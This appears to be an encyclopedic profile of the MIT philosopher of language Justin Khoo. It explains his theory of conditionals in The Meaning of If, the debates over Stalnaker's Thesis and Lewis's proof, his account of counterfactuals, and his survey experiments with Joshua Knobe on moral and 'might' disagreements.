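# Justin Khoo, philosopher of language at MIT

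## Who is Justin Khoo, and how did he come to the philosophy of language?

Justin Khoo is an associate professor of philosophy at MIT. He works in the philosophy of language, the study of what words mean and what people do with them, and many of his papers are about small, common words such as "if", "might" and "wrong". His largest single work, *The Meaning of If* (2022), sets out a theory of conditionals, which are sentences of the form "if A, then C". He also writes about political speech, and in July 2020 he contributed a short essay on bots and free speech to a symposium on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just released.

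### Education and appointments

Khoo went to college to become a musician. According to *A logical look at the subjectivity of speech*, a 2021 MIT News profile, he left music school after a year, moved home to Northern California and enrolled at Santa Rosa Junior College. In an interview with Richard Marshall for *3:AM* magazine, he called philosophy "an accident". He had found that he did not love music enough to make a career of it, and on a whim he signed up for two courses that met at the same time, an introduction to philosophy and a course on rhetoric. After the first philosophy class, he asked the teacher, Michael Aparicio, which one to take. Aparicio told him that rhetoric would teach him how to win a debate, whereas philosophers are after the truth.

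In Aparicio's course, Khoo was gripped by scepticism, the problem in Descartes and Hume of how anyone can be sure of what they think they know. MIT News describes his research as still, in some ways, a response to that problem. The connection is loose, since Khoo studies the language people use to claim knowledge or hedge it, including what a speaker commits to by choosing "must" over "might", rather than arguing with the sceptic on the sceptic's terms.

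Khoo took 24 philosophy classes at the University of California at Davis and, apart from a minor in sociology, did nothing else. He took metaphysics with Josh Parsons, who encouraged students to find their own solutions to philosophical puzzles. Khoo told Marshall that he first thought of going to graduate school during that class. The writing sample for his applications was about deflationism, roughly the view that calling "snow is white" true adds nothing to saying that snow is white. According to the author note at Alibris, a bookseller, he received his BA in 2006 and his PhD from Yale in 2013.

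Khoo was publishing on conditionals, or "if" sentences, well before he finished his doctorate in 2013. While at Yale, Khoo (2011) wrote a reply to the philosopher Anthony Gillies on how "if" combines with words like "usually". He gave special thanks in the paper to Kai von Fintel, a linguist at MIT, and Zoltán Szabó, a philosopher at Yale. The bibliography at Philosophie.ch lists two more of his papers on conditionals from 2013.

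MIT's pages give different dates for when Khoo joined the faculty. His department profile, MIT Philosophy's *Justin Khoo*, gives 2013. The announcement of his appointment, MIT News' *SHASS welcomes 10 new faculty members* (2014), lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in 2013–14 and an assistant professor from the autumn of 2014. The announcement is probably right, since it is more specific and closer to the event, and the profile probably counts the postdoctoral year as part of the appointment. He received tenure in 2021. As of June 2026, the department still lists him as an associate professor, the rank below full professor.

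### A department with two halves

Philosophers at MIT share the Department of Linguistics and Philosophy with linguists. According to MIT's catalogue, the two sections have separate chairs, faculties, admissions and degree requirements, but share several intellectual interests and one undergraduate major. In its report for 2020–21, MIT counted 27 faculty members and 74 graduate students across both.

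A formal semanticist writes rules that compute the conditions under which a sentence is true from the meanings of its words. One can study these rules as logic, proving what follows from what. But they are also supposed to describe English, so they yield predictions about which pairs of sentences speakers should hear as contradictory and which sentences they should accept as true in a given situation. If speakers don't respond as predicted, something in the theory has to change. Khoo addressed both the logical and the descriptive task in a 2019 paper in *Mind*, where he noted that the best logical theory of a word and the best account of speakers' intuitions about it sometimes seem to diverge.

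Linguists have long tested such predictions by asking a few speakers, often themselves. Surveying several hundred strangers is a natural extension of this method, with the advantage that the strangers have no theory of their own to defend. Khoo told MIT News that he approaches language both as a philosopher worried about its misuse and as a descriptive linguist who wants to know how people actually use it.

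Khoo's advising and research connect the department's philosophy and linguistics sections. Matthew Mandelkern (2023), a philosopher at New York University who took his doctorate at MIT in 2017, lists in his *curriculum vitae* a dissertation committee of three philosophers (Robert Stalnaker, Stephen Yablo and Khoo) and two linguists (von Fintel and Irene Heim). Khoo's account of "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" relies on the linguist Sabine Iatridou's work on the many unrelated languages that use the past tense in such sentences. The department had less influence on Khoo's surveys. His best-known collaborator on them is Joshua Knobe, who teaches at Yale, where Khoo was a student.

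### Teaching, the Handbook and public work

Khoo often builds current events into his classes. In his undergraduate seminar Language, Information, and Power, he has had students look at candidates who contradict themselves. Citing the philosopher Michael Lynch, Khoo suggested that a contradiction may win votes rather than lose them, because listeners have to resolve it somehow and each can settle on the side they already like. MIT News gives no figures on whether this happens.

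*The Routledge Handbook of Social and Political Philosophy of Language* (2021), which Khoo edited with Rachel Katharine Sterken of the University of Hong Kong, reflects the same interest. Its 24 chapters, all written for the volume, are divided into four parts. The first covers method and foundations, including speech act theory, the study of what people do by speaking, such as promising or ordering. The second, on "non-ideal" semantics and pragmatics, covers lying, propaganda and protest. Philosophers of language have usually assumed that speakers are honest and want to inform each other, and these chapters are about what happens when that assumption fails. The third part covers harms, from slurs to the extinction of languages, and the fourth covers applications, with a chapter on free speech by Ishani Maitra and Mary Kate McGowan.

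Khoo's own chapter, "Code Words", is about expressions such as "inner city" that can prompt prejudiced inferences while still allowing the speaker to deny them. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, mistakenly lists Rebecca Mason's chapter "Hermeneutical Injustice" under his name as well.

Khoo has made a series of four short videos for a general audience, *Conditionals*, for the philosophy site Wi-Phi. He begins with the material conditional of elementary logic, which makes "if A, then C" false only when A is true and C is false, and he explains its problems in the second video. In *Conditionals Pt. 3* he considers a replacement, on which "if" expresses a necessary connection between A and C, and shows that it avoids those problems but faces a similar one. The last video introduces a more radical theory, the conditional assertion theory, and ends with a problem for that too, so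 the series does not settle on a theory.

In 2025 Khoo was a guest on *Tomayto Tomahto*, a podcast on language by Talia Sherman, then an undergraduate at Brown University. According to Benjamin Daniel's (2025) summary in MIT's *Philosophy of language* notice, he argued that philosophy asks the most fundamental questions anyone can articulate, and that asking them may undermine the frameworks other disciplines rely on.

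### Some working ideas

When a dinner guest says, "It's getting late," his sentence is about the time, but he conveys that he would like to go home. Philosophers and linguists call the study of what sentences mean semantics, and the study of what speakers convey by using them pragmatics. If the host looks hurt, the guest can say that he was only remarking on the hour, and nothing in the meaning of his words proves otherwise. Khoo's view of "inner city" depends on speakers being able to make this kind of denial.

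The contrast also appears between sentences that seem to make the same point. Someone in front of a Vermeer can say "That's a beautiful painting" or "I think that painting looks good". MIT News explains, in an example built on Khoo's work, that the speaker may seem to doubt her own judgement if she says the second. Her friends can dispute the first remark, but they can hardly deny that she thinks the painting looks good.

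The standard account of how speakers convey more than their words mean goes back to the British philosopher Paul Grice, whose papers on the subject were collected in 1989 as *Studies in the Way of Words*. Suppose your flatmate leaves an empty milk carton on the counter. You see it and learn that there is no milk, but she has not told you so, even if she hoped you would notice. Now suppose she catches your eye and holds the carton up. This time she wants you to think that the milk is gone and to see that she wants this, and your seeing it is part of how the message gets across. She has a communicative intention, the aim of getting an audience to recognise a thought that she wants to share. Because the difference between the two cases lies entirely in what she intends, the notion is an obvious one to apply to text produced by a machine, and it bears on Khoo's essay about GPT-3.

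Semanticists usually represent what a sentence says with possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could be, with every detail settled. If you have lost your keys, and they must be in your coat, in the car or at the office, then the worlds you cannot yet rule out fall into three groups. "The keys aren't in the coat" is true in the car and office groups and false in the coat group. On this approach, the content of the sentence is the set of worlds where it is true, and to learn it is to rule out the worlds where it is false. Logical relations can then be defined by comparing sets. One sentence entails another when every world in the first set is also in the second.

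The model is crude in places. Sentences that are true in the same worlds have the same content, so "seven is prime" and "nine is not prime", which are both true in every world, say the same thing. A contradiction is true in no world, so a listener who accepted one would rule out every world. Presumably the candidate in Khoo's seminar can succeed because no listener accepts both halves of the contradiction.

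Context helps determine what a word contributes to the meaning of a sentence. If Ann says "I am a doctor" and Bob says "I am not a doctor", they have not contradicted each other, because "I" refers to Ann when she says it and to Bob when he does. Contextualists hold that words such as "might" and "wrong" also vary with context, though less visibly. A contextualist about morality could hold that "wrong" means something like "wrong by the standards of my community". The problem for this view is that two people who say "killing is wrong" and "no, it isn't" plainly disagree, whereas Ann and Bob do not. In much of his work, Khoo tries to find out how much this difference proves.

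Context is also what the people in a conversation take for granted. Robert Stalnaker, Khoo's senior colleague at MIT, modelled it as the set of possible worlds compatible with everything the speakers jointly presuppose. To assert something is to propose shrinking that set. If you tell your flatmate that the keys aren't in the coat and she accepts it, you both rule out the worlds where they are and go on to search the car. If she says "I just felt them in the pocket", the set stays as it was. Khoo told Marshall that he returns to Stalnaker's *Context and Content* more than to any other book. Jonathan Bennett's *A Philosophical Guide to Conditionals* got him interested in conditionals.

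### The research in outline

Khoo has published more on conditionals than on any other topic. This work runs from the 2011 reply, through papers on the probabilities of conditionals and on "what would have happened", to *The Meaning of If*, in which he argues that people use conditionals to communicate how they are disposed to infer. In 2015 he began publishing on disagreement, especially over moral claims and over epistemic modals, words such as "might" and "probably" that speakers use to say what some evidence leaves open or supports. The survey with Knobe is part of this work. His papers on political speech start with a 2017 article on code words.

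Since 2024 Khoo has turned to taste and fiction. He co-hosts a film podcast, *Cows in the Field*, and had long used horror films as examples. "There really is no property of being scary," he told MIT News in 2021. There are only different people's responses, he said, and talking as if there were such a property gives people something in common to argue over. In "Judging for ourselves" (2025), he considers what happens when a friend you trust tells you that *The Shining* is scary. You may well believe it and skip the film, but if you then tell others "*The Shining* is scary!", you mislead them, because they will assume you have seen it. Repeating a friend's report that the keys are in the car doesn't mislead people in this way. Khoo argues that existing explanations of this difference are inadequate and offers a new one.

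"Uncertainty in the absence of fact" (2026) develops the same theme further. Khoo uses a grammatical test to pick out words that fit the frame "she finds it ...". One can find a film scary, but not find it two hours long. He observes that a person can suspend belief about claims made with these words without being at all uncertain. You might hold off deciding whether a strange new dish is tasty even though you aren't missing any further fact about it. The possible-worlds picture has no obvious way to explain this, since it treats suspending belief as leaving open both worlds where the claim is true and worlds where it is false, which looks like uncertainty. Khoo responds that such claims are non-factual. He had already said something similar in *The Meaning of If*, where he holds that conditionals do not represent the world.

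The paper "Seeing the Fictional" (2024) asks whether people who watch a film see the events in it. If Smith has watched *Star Wars* and Bob has only read the novelisation, it seems obvious that Smith has seen Darth Vader kill Obi-Wan Kenobi and Bob hasn't. But according to Khoo, no philosopher who works on fiction thinks Smith has literally seen this.

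## What does "if" mean, according to Khoo?

Suppose someone rolls a fair die and hides the result. Most people would say there is a two-thirds chance that if the die landed on a prime, it landed on an odd number, because two of the three primes on a die (2, 3 and 5) are odd. Khoo and Marshall used this example, and much of Khoo's work on conditionals tries to explain how two-thirds could be right.

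The material conditional has a probability of five-sixths, because it is false only when the die lands on 2, the one prime that isn't odd. The problem is the outcomes 1, 4 and 6, where the antecedent is false and the material conditional is therefore true. If the English sentence were true on none of these, it would be true only on 3 and 5, and its probability would be one-third. For its probability to be two-thirds, the sentence would somehow have to count as two-thirds true on each of the non-prime outcomes.

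People also seem to bet as if the answer were two-thirds. In *Conditionals, indeterminacy, and triviality*, which he wrote before the book, Khoo imagines two people betting on the sentence. Whoever bets on it wins on a 3 or a 5 and loses on a 2. They call the bet off on a 1, 4 or 6, because none of those rolls could settle who was right. Whoever bets against it should want odds of two to one.

The general claim, known as Stalnaker's Thesis, is that the probability of "if A, then C" equals the probability of C given A. Khoo names it after Frank Ramsey, who suggested something like it much earlier. It also fits cases that don't involve dice, such as Khoo's example of the Chicago Bulls, who were nearly unbeatable when Michael Jordan played. Even if you don't know whether Jordan played last night, you will think it very likely that if he played, the Bulls won, and very unlikely that if he played,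 it rained in the Sahara. If these were material conditionals, both would be likely whenever you were fairly sure he hadn't played.

### Lewis's proof

In 1976 David Lewis published a proof that made the Thesis look untenable. Suppose the Thesis holds for every rational person, whatever they have learned. If you learn that the die landed on an odd number, the probability of odd given prime becomes 1, so the conditional must have probability 1 too. If you learn that it landed on an even number, both probabilities become 0. Before you learn either, odd and even are equally likely, so the conditional's probability should be the average of 1 and 0, which is one-half, but the Thesis says it is two-thirds.

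One-half is the probability that the die landed on an odd number. The same reasoning works for nearly any conditional, and each time the conditional's probability turns out to equal the probability of its consequent. In their course notes *Triviality and Tenability*, Boylan and Mandelkern give the example "If the car crashes, the airbag will go off." You can be confident of that while thinking that the airbag almost certainly won't go off.

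Some philosophers concluded that conditionals aren't true or false, so their "probabilities" are not probabilities of truth. Others, including Lewis, went back to the material conditional and tried to explain away judgements like the one about the die. Khoo thought both responses were too radical, and in the earlier paper he tried to keep both truth conditions and the Thesis.

### The Bounding Puzzle

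*The Meaning of If* begins with a puzzle about learning. Suppose your keys could be in the coat, in the car or at the office, and your flatmate tells you, "If they aren't in the car, they're at the office." What have you learned? Apparently only that they are in the car or at the office, which is what the material conditional amounts to here. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the three principles from which Khoo builds the puzzle:

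- **Conditionalization+**: when you come to believe something, you rule out at least every possibility in which it is false.
- **Strength**: "if A, then C" can be false when the material conditional is true.
- **Weak Sufficiency**: when you come to accept "if A, then C", and you think A and C might both be true, you come to believe the material conditional and nothing more.

Each is plausible, but they can't all be true. Strength implies that there is a possibility in which the keys are in the car or at the office but your flatmate's conditional is false. (Presumably the keys are in the car, and the coat is the next place to look.) Conditionalization+ implies that you rule out this possibility when you accept what she said. But learning only that the keys are in the car or at the office would not rule it out, because in that possibility they are in the car. So you have learned something more,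 and Weak Sufficiency is false.

Anyone who thinks "if" is the material conditional can avoid the problem by denying Strength. Paul Grice, Lewis, Frank Jackson and Timothy Williamson have all defended that view. A 1981 proof by Allan Gibbard also lends it support. As Khoo and Mandelkern (2018) explain, Gibbard showed that any conditional obeying certain plausible principles is equivalent to the material one. They call this startling because there is so much evidence that English "if" is not the material conditional. The die example is a small part of that evidence, since a defender of the material conditional has to explain why nearly everyone answers two-thirds when, on that view, the correct answer is five-sixths.

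### Dispositions to infer

Khoo's own solution starts from how people use conditionals. When your flatmate says of your keys, "If they aren't in the car, they're at the office", she expresses a disposition to infer that they are at the office from the premise that they aren't in the car, together with what she already knows. Khoo models this disposition with sequences of possible worlds, a device that Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1976. The first world in a sequence is the way things actually are. The later ones are a plan for what to infer if you had to rule out the earlier ones.

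The sequences ⟨car, office, coat⟩ and ⟨car, coat, office⟩ agree on the facts, since the keys are in the car in both. They differ in where you would conclude the keys were if they turned out not to be in the car. "If A, then C" is true at a sequence when C is true at the first world in it where A is true. Your flatmate's sentence is therefore true at the first sequence and false at the second.

According to Khoo, the puzzle depends on an ambiguity in "possibility", which can mean either a world or a sequence. If possibilities are worlds, Strength is false, because no world by itself makes the material conditional true and the "if" sentence false. If they are sequences, Weak Sufficiency is false, because accepting the conditional rules out ⟨car, coat, office⟩ but learning "car or office" does not.

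Khoo explains why you seem to learn nothing extra by proposing that your beliefs about the facts settle which conditionals you believe. Roughly, if you think A may be true and have ruled out A without C, you are already disposed to infer C from A. Once you have ruled out the coat, you don't need to decide separately what to infer if the keys aren't in the car. If you have ruled out A altogether, you are disposed to infer from it only what it entails. So you don't believe every conditional whose antecedent you think is false, as you would if "if" were the material conditional.

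Khoo points out that being disposed to infer C from A can't just mean that you would believe C if you came to believe A. You might believe "If my business partner were cheating me, I would never find out." But if you came to believe that your partner was cheating you, you would not conclude that you would never find out, since you just had. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Khoo gives no explicit alternative, and suspects that we understand these dispositions only because we already understand conditionals, which would make the explanation circular. The reviewer doesn't think this is fatal, only that the dispositions explain less than they seem to.

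I think the damage is limited in another way too.

Van Fraassen read the sequences as random draws of worlds, without mentioning dispositions, and the formal theory works equally well on his reading. The circularity is therefore a problem only for Khoo's account of what the sequences represent. But that account is the most original part of the book, since several other philosophers use the same formal tools.

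The reviewer also worries that the puzzle extends beyond belief. If Bashir hopes that Alia is in Lisbon or Porto, it seems to follow that he hopes that, if she isn't in Lisbon, she's in Porto. Supposing and wanting behave the same way. Khoo's solution depends on a principle about believing conditionals, so he would need a similar principle for each of these attitudes, which would make the theory less tidy.

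Being confident of an "or" sentence, however, doesn't always justify confidence in the matching conditional. Suppose Bashir gives a probability of 0.7 to Alia being in Lisbon, 0.1 to Porto and 0.2 to anywhere outside Portugal. He is fairly confident (0.8) that she is in Lisbon or Porto. But given that she isn't in Lisbon, the probability that she is in Porto is only one third (0.1/0.3), so he should not be confident that if she isn't in Lisbon, she is in Porto. Stalnaker's Thesis gives the right result here, which makes it more pressing to show that the Thesis can survive Lewis's proof.

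### Back to the die

In the same year as Lewis's proof, van Fraassen showed that a restricted form of the Thesis could hold after all. According to *Sequence and Consequence* (2024), the Thesis holds in his models for every conditional whose antecedent doesn't contain a conditional. Boylan and Mandelkern give a simple finite version and credit their presentation largely to Khoo, Paolo Santorio and Simon Goldstein.

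For the die, there are six worlds, which can be ordered in 720 ways. If the worlds are drawn at random, one at a time and without replacement, all 720 sequences are equally likely. Of these, 360 start with a prime, and in 240 of those the prime is 3 or 5. The other 360 start with 1, 4 or 6, so you have to read on until you reach a prime. That prime is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 5, so it is odd in another 240 sequences. The conditional is therefore true at 480 of the 720 sequences, or two-thirds. The material conditional is true at 600, because it is also true at the 120 sequences that start with a non-prime and reach 2 before 3 or 5.

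The same count shows where Lewis's proof fails. Among the sequences that start with an odd number, the conditional's probability is 8/9 rather than 1, because some start with a 1 and then reach a 2 before any other prime. Among those that start with an even number, its probability is 4/9 rather than 0. The average of 8/9 and 4/9 is two-thirds, as it should be.

But if you learn that the die landed on an even number, you should give "if it landed on a prime, it landed on an odd number" a probability of 0, not 4/9. Boylan and Mandelkern get this result by making the conditional depend on your evidence: you look for the first world that is compatible with what you know and where the antecedent is true. Once you know that the number is even, the die always landed on 2 in that world, so the probability is 0. On this approach, the same words express something different once your evidence changes,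 whereas Lewis assumed that a single conditional satisfies the Thesis both before and after you learn something. Khoo's theory allows the same approach, since it concerns dispositions to infer C from A plus background knowledge.

*Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, Rational Updating* discusses natural judgements about dice that seem to expose people to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. With the die above, you might pay $4 for a ticket worth $6 if the conditional is true, and also bet $3 at even money that the number is even. If you learn that the number is odd, you can sell the ticket for $6, a gain of $2, but you lose the $3 bet. If you learn that it is even, you win $3, but the ticket is worthless and you have lost the $4 you paid for it. Either way you lose $1. Khoo could reply that the sentence you price at nothing after learning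 that the number is even isn't the one you paid $4 for.

Philosophers also disagree about how your probabilities should change when you learn a conditional. Suppose a reliable witness tells you that if the die landed on a prime, it landed on an odd number. If you cross out every sequence at which this is false, the probability of a prime stays at one-half. If you cross out only the outcome 2, the probability falls to two-fifths. On the classical rule, conditionalization, your new probabilities are your old ones given what you have learned. Khoo proposes a rule for learning conditionals that allows violations of conditionalization. *Learning conditionals* (2024) defends the classical rule and argues that the norms governing assertion and belief can serve much the same purpose as Khoo's rule.

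*Knives out* (Khoo 2025) is Khoo's reply to three critics. He thanked them for engaging with ideas that had long "seemed to matter to no one besides myself (and maybe my publisher)". *Learning conditionals* appeared in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry*, so its author is probably one of the three.

### The coin that Jones glimpsed

Stalnaker's Thesis also faces counterexamples that don't depend on Lewis's proof. Khoo told Marshall one that he owes to Stephen Yablo. Someone has tossed a coin that you know to be weighted towards tails. Jones caught a glimpse of it and tells you how it landed. You can't quite make out what she says, but you are fairly sure that it was "heads". Khoo gives no figures, but these fit the story:

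| | Jones said "heads" | Jones said "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin landed heads | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Coin landed tails | 0.55 | 0.15 |

"If Jones is correct, the coin landed heads" seems likely, because she probably said "heads". But "If Jones is correct, she said 'heads'" seems unlikely, because the coin probably landed tails. According to the Thesis, the two conditionals must be equally likely. The probability that Jones is correct is 0.40, and the probability that the coin landed heads and she said so is 0.25. Given that she is correct, both consequents therefore have a probability of 0.25/0.40, or 0.625.

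Khoo explains this in *Probabilities of Conditionals in Context* (2016) by proposing that a conditional depends on a background division of the possibilities, often set by a question the speakers have in mind. When you suppose that Jones is correct, you hold the answer to that question fixed. For "If Jones is correct, the coin landed heads", the question is what she said. Supposing she was correct, the coin landed heads if she said "heads" and tails if she said "tails". So the conditional is true exactly when she said "heads", which has a probability of 0.8. For "If Jones is correct, she said 'heads'", you hold fixed how the coin landed, so the conditional is true exactly when it landed heads, which has a probability of 0.3.

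If you held fixed how the coin landed while considering "If Jones is correct, the coin landed heads", the sentence would be equivalent to "the coin landed heads", and the "if" clause would add nothing. Khoo argues that people almost never interpret conditionals that way. When the context raises no suitable question, speakers hold nothing fixed beyond what they already presuppose, and the Thesis holds. He thus explains why the counterexamples exist and why they are rare.

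Boylan and Mandelkern use a betting case to argue that people who depart from the Thesis aren't always just bad at probability. An urn holds 60 double-headed coins, 20 fair coins and 20 double-tailed coins. Ginger picks one at random and looks at it before deciding whether to flip it. She always flips a fair or double-tailed coin, but flips a double-headed one only a third of the time. Given that she flips the coin, the probability of heads is 0.5. But suppose you bet that if she flips it, it will land heads, and the coin turns out to be double-headed. You could reasonably insist that you have won even if she never flips it. If you settle bets this way, you should put your bet's probability of winning at 0.7 (0.6 for the double-headed coins plus 0.1 for the fair ones), and it is hard to see what mistake you would be making.

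### What would have happened

The conditionals so far have been indicative. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is subjunctive, and believing it requires believing in something like a conspiracy. Some linguists and philosophers hold that the past tense in such sentences marks distance from reality rather than time. Khoo thinks it is an ordinary past tense that refers to a time before the shooting, when a speaker could have said, "If Oswald doesn't shoot Kennedy, someone else will."

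This works because, on Khoo's view, the counterfactual possibilities available at a given time share all of history up to then and differ only afterwards. If nobody tossed a coin yesterday, no possibility still open today includes a toss yesterday. To talk about what the coin would have done, you have to go back to a time when someone could still have tossed it. By contrast, possibilities compatible with what you know can differ about the past as well as the future, because you can be ignorant of both. If people everywhere think of counterfactual possibilities this way, it is no surprise that unrelated languages use the past tense to talk about them.

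Going back in time doesn't guarantee an answer. In "No fact of the middle" (2021; abstract on PhilPeople), Khoo argues that the only truths about what would have happened are those that other facts settle. His example is a fair coin that nobody flips, where nothing determines whether it would have landed heads. The die that landed on a 4 raised much the same problem.

Khoo gives the example of a card game in which Amy folds against Beth, who has the stronger hand. Someone who has seen both hands says, "If Amy had called, she would have lost." Another onlooker knows that Amy was cheating and could see Beth's cards, so she would have called only with a winning hand. This onlooker concludes that if Amy had called, she would have won. Both remarks seem true, though they appear to contradict each other. Philosophers call the second onlooker's reading backtracking, because it changes more of the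 past, including who had the stronger hand, to explain why Amy would have called.

On Khoo's account, the two speakers go back to different times. The one who says Amy would have lost goes back only to the moment before she folded, with the cards already dealt. The one who says she would have won goes back further, to a time when she could still have been dealt a better hand. Khoo argues that people normally choose the later time because we like to interpret each other charitably, and fewer possibilities are open then that could make the conditional false. Saying "she would have called only if she had the winning hand" draws attention to the earlier time. But this charity has to be a general habit, because someone charitably interpreting "If Amy had called, she would have won" on its own would choose the earlier time, since the sentence is false at the later one.

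Khoo also wants to explain why some conditionals can't be about historical possibilities. "If Alia is in Porto, Bashir is in Lisbon" can only be about what we know. If it were about the possibilities that history leaves open now, it would be equivalent to "Bashir is in Lisbon", because those possibilities all agree about the present, so Bashir is in Lisbon in all of them or in none. Khoo rules out this reading with a principle he calls Avoid Trivialization, on which we should not interpret a complex sentence as equivalent, given what we know, to one of its parts. The principle also explains why "John is in Paris or in France" sounds odd.

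The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises Khoo for taking tense seriously but doubts that this principle can explain the restriction. It seems too strong, since "Zahia is pregnant and she's expecting a girl" is good English even though the second half entails the first. It also seems too easy to override. Someone can say that Alia is in Paris if Bashir is, and that she is in Paris if he isn't, to convey that she is in Paris. But no context gives the sentence about Porto and Lisbon a historical reading. Because speakers can override the principle but not the restriction, the reviewer concludes that the restriction is part of the grammar and that the principle explains it poorly.

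## What do speakers convey with "might", "wrong" and "inner city"?

Khoo argues that a speaker who utters an "if" sentence conveys a way of reasoning and not just a fact. In his work on "might", "wrong" and "inner city", he also distinguishes what a sentence means from what a speaker does by uttering it. He argues that philosophers who confuse the two misunderstand moral disagreement and wrongly attribute hidden meanings to political code words.

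### The argument from disagreement

The objection to contextualism about moral claims such as "killing is wrong" is that two people plainly disagree even though each may be right about the standards of their own community. Khoo traces the objection back at least to G. E. Moore, and many philosophers since have taken it to show that the view is false.

The objection depends on what Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2016), call the exclusion inference. On this inference, when two speakers disagree, the best explanation is that their claims can't both be true, so at least one of them must be saying something false. Khoo and Knobe think philosophers had good reason to accept this. If Kara in Australia says "It's raining here" and Tim in Boston says "It's not raining here", both can be right, and it would be odd for Tim to start with "No". If they were arguing about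 whether 3,677 is prime, one of them would have to be wrong, and "No" would be fine.

But people also say "no" to things they believe. If someone tells you that John ate some of the cookies, you can answer "No, he ate all of them". You agree that he ate some, but you object to the suggestion that he left a few. A defender of the exclusion inference can set this case aside, since nothing similar seems to happen when people argue about whether a stabbing was wrong. Khoo and Knobe therefore tested moral cases directly.

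### The student and the Pentar

In their first experiment, 248 people read about Dylan, who tries out an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong. Jim, an American student, overhears him and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In one version Sam is another student. In the others, the speaker Jim contradicts is a member of an isolated warrior culture in the Amazon or an alien called a Pentar. Khoo told Marshall that Pentars care only about maximising the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

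Each participant rated one statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Some rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No", and the rest rated whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect. In a second experiment, with 521 people, Khoo and Knobe removed the "No" and asked outright whether the speakers disagreed. The average ratings were:

| Jim is arguing with | "No" is appropriate (first experiment) | One must be incorrect (first) | They disagree (second experiment) | One must be incorrect (second) |
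|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| A member of the warrior culture | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| A Pentar | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

In every version, people thought Jim disagreed with the other speaker, but they became less sure that at least one of them had to be incorrect as the other speaker became more foreign. In the first experiment, the gap between these two judgments was statistically significant only for the Pentar. In the second, it was significant in all three versions, including the one with two students.

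The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average participant was roughly undecided in the Pentar case. These ratings therefore don't show that most people thought neither speaker was wrong. Each participant also answered only one question, so nobody said both that the speakers disagreed and that neither had to be incorrect. Still, the two kinds of rating differed, though they should have matched if people generally inferred error from disagreement.

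A third experiment, with 299 people, included a dispute about a plain fact. A Pentar says that Napoleon always went into battle on a helicopter, and Jim says "No". Participants rated the "No" at 5.6 and the claim that one of them must be incorrect at 5.2, which is not a significant difference. For the stabbing, the ratings were 5.1 and 3.7.

Khoo and Knobe take these results as evidence against invariantism, the view that "wrong" contributes the same thing to a sentence in every context. If invariantism were true, anyone who knew English should be able to tell that Jim or the Pentar must be incorrect. An invariantist can reply that participants were giving their moral opinions, not reporting what the word means. Someone who thinks we shouldn't judge other cultures, let alone other species, might say that both speakers could be correct even if the meaning of "wrong" rules it out. Khoo and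 Knobe acknowledge that this reply is possible and don't call their evidence decisive.

The Napoleon figures give the reply some support. Two contradictory claims about helicopters can't both be right, yet the average rating was 5.2, not close to 7, so people's answers to this question only loosely follow the meanings of words. The invariantist still has to explain why the average falls to 3.7 for the stabbing, but a widespread opinion about morality could be the reason.

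### What the speakers propose

To explain how Jim and the Pentar could disagree without contradicting each other, Khoo and Knobe start from Stalnaker's idea that to assert something is to propose a change to what the people in a conversation take for granted. They add that a context includes a set of norms, and that "X is wrong" is true in a context if its norms forbid X. Often, though, the people in a conversation haven't settled which norms are in force.

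They represent an unsettled conversation as a set of fully settled contexts. Suppose there are two, one whose norms forbid stabbing passers-by and one whose norms don't, and that everyone agrees about what Dylan did. When Jim says that Dylan did something wrong, he proposes to throw out the second context. The Pentar proposes to throw out the first. Accepting both proposals would leave no contexts, which is why Jim and the Pentar disagree. But a claim counts as false in an unsettled conversation only if it is false in every one of the contexts. As long as neither speaker gives way, both contexts remain, so neither claim is false.

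Neither claim is true either, which doesn't quite fit the survey, where participants could answer that both judgements "could actually be correct". Khoo and Knobe also describe a version in which the first speaker has already been talking among his own people, who accept what he says. His claim is then true in that earlier conversation. They present this as proof that a contextualist can explain the results, but leave open whether this explanation is the best one.

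The account covers only people who are talking to each other. A student and a Pentar who never meet make no proposals to each other, but they still seem to disagree about Dylan. Khoo and Knobe tentatively suggest that two people can disagree without talking if they are disposed to reject each other's claims. Disagreement could then be one-sided. If Sue is mistaken about Jim's surname but would defer to him, he disagrees with her but she doesn't disagree with him. Khoo and Knobe think this is the right result.

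### Fat Tony might be dead

Khoo had already found a sharper contrast with "might". In a story he adapted from Knobe and the philosopher Seth Yalcin, a mobster called Fat Tony fakes his death. Smith, an expert who has seen only the planted evidence, says, "Fat Tony might be dead."

In *Modal disagreements* (2015), Khoo gave this story to 60 people and told them that they knew Tony was alive. Those asked whether they would reply with something like "No, Fat Tony is alive" gave an average rating of 5.03, while those asked whether what Smith said was false gave an average of 2.42. For another story, in which a character wrongly said that Jim was at home, the averages were 5.60 and 6.10. So people did not treat Smith's remark as they treated an ordinary mistake. One weakness is that the reply to Smith combines "No" with important news, so some participants may have endorsed it mainly to tell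 him that Tony was alive.

The mechanism for "wrong" applies only partly to "might", which doesn't involve norms here. According to Khoo, someone who says that Tony might be dead proposes that the people in the conversation not take it for granted that he is alive. Anyone who knows he is alive wants them to take that for granted, and so has a reason to say "No". The two proposals are incompatible, as they were with Jim and the Pentar. But Smith's claim can be true, because the evidence he is talking about leaves open the possibility that Tony is dead.

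But people can make incompatible proposals without disagreeing. Suppose your flatmate says that the keys might be in the coat or might be in the car, and nowhere else. You answer, "I just checked the coat, so they must be in the car." She proposed keeping the coat as a possibility and you propose ruling it out, yet you aren't disagreeing with her. Khoo and Knobe raise a case of this form and say they aren't sure how to solve the problem.

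Relativists about "might" had relied on disagreements like the one over Fat Tony. On their view, "Fat Tony might be dead" expresses the same claim whoever utters it, but whether the claim is true depends on the evidence of the person assessing it. If so, people who know that Tony is alive should call it false. A relativist can reply that assessors don't always use everything they know, and that Khoo's participants may have been judging Smith by what Smith had seen.

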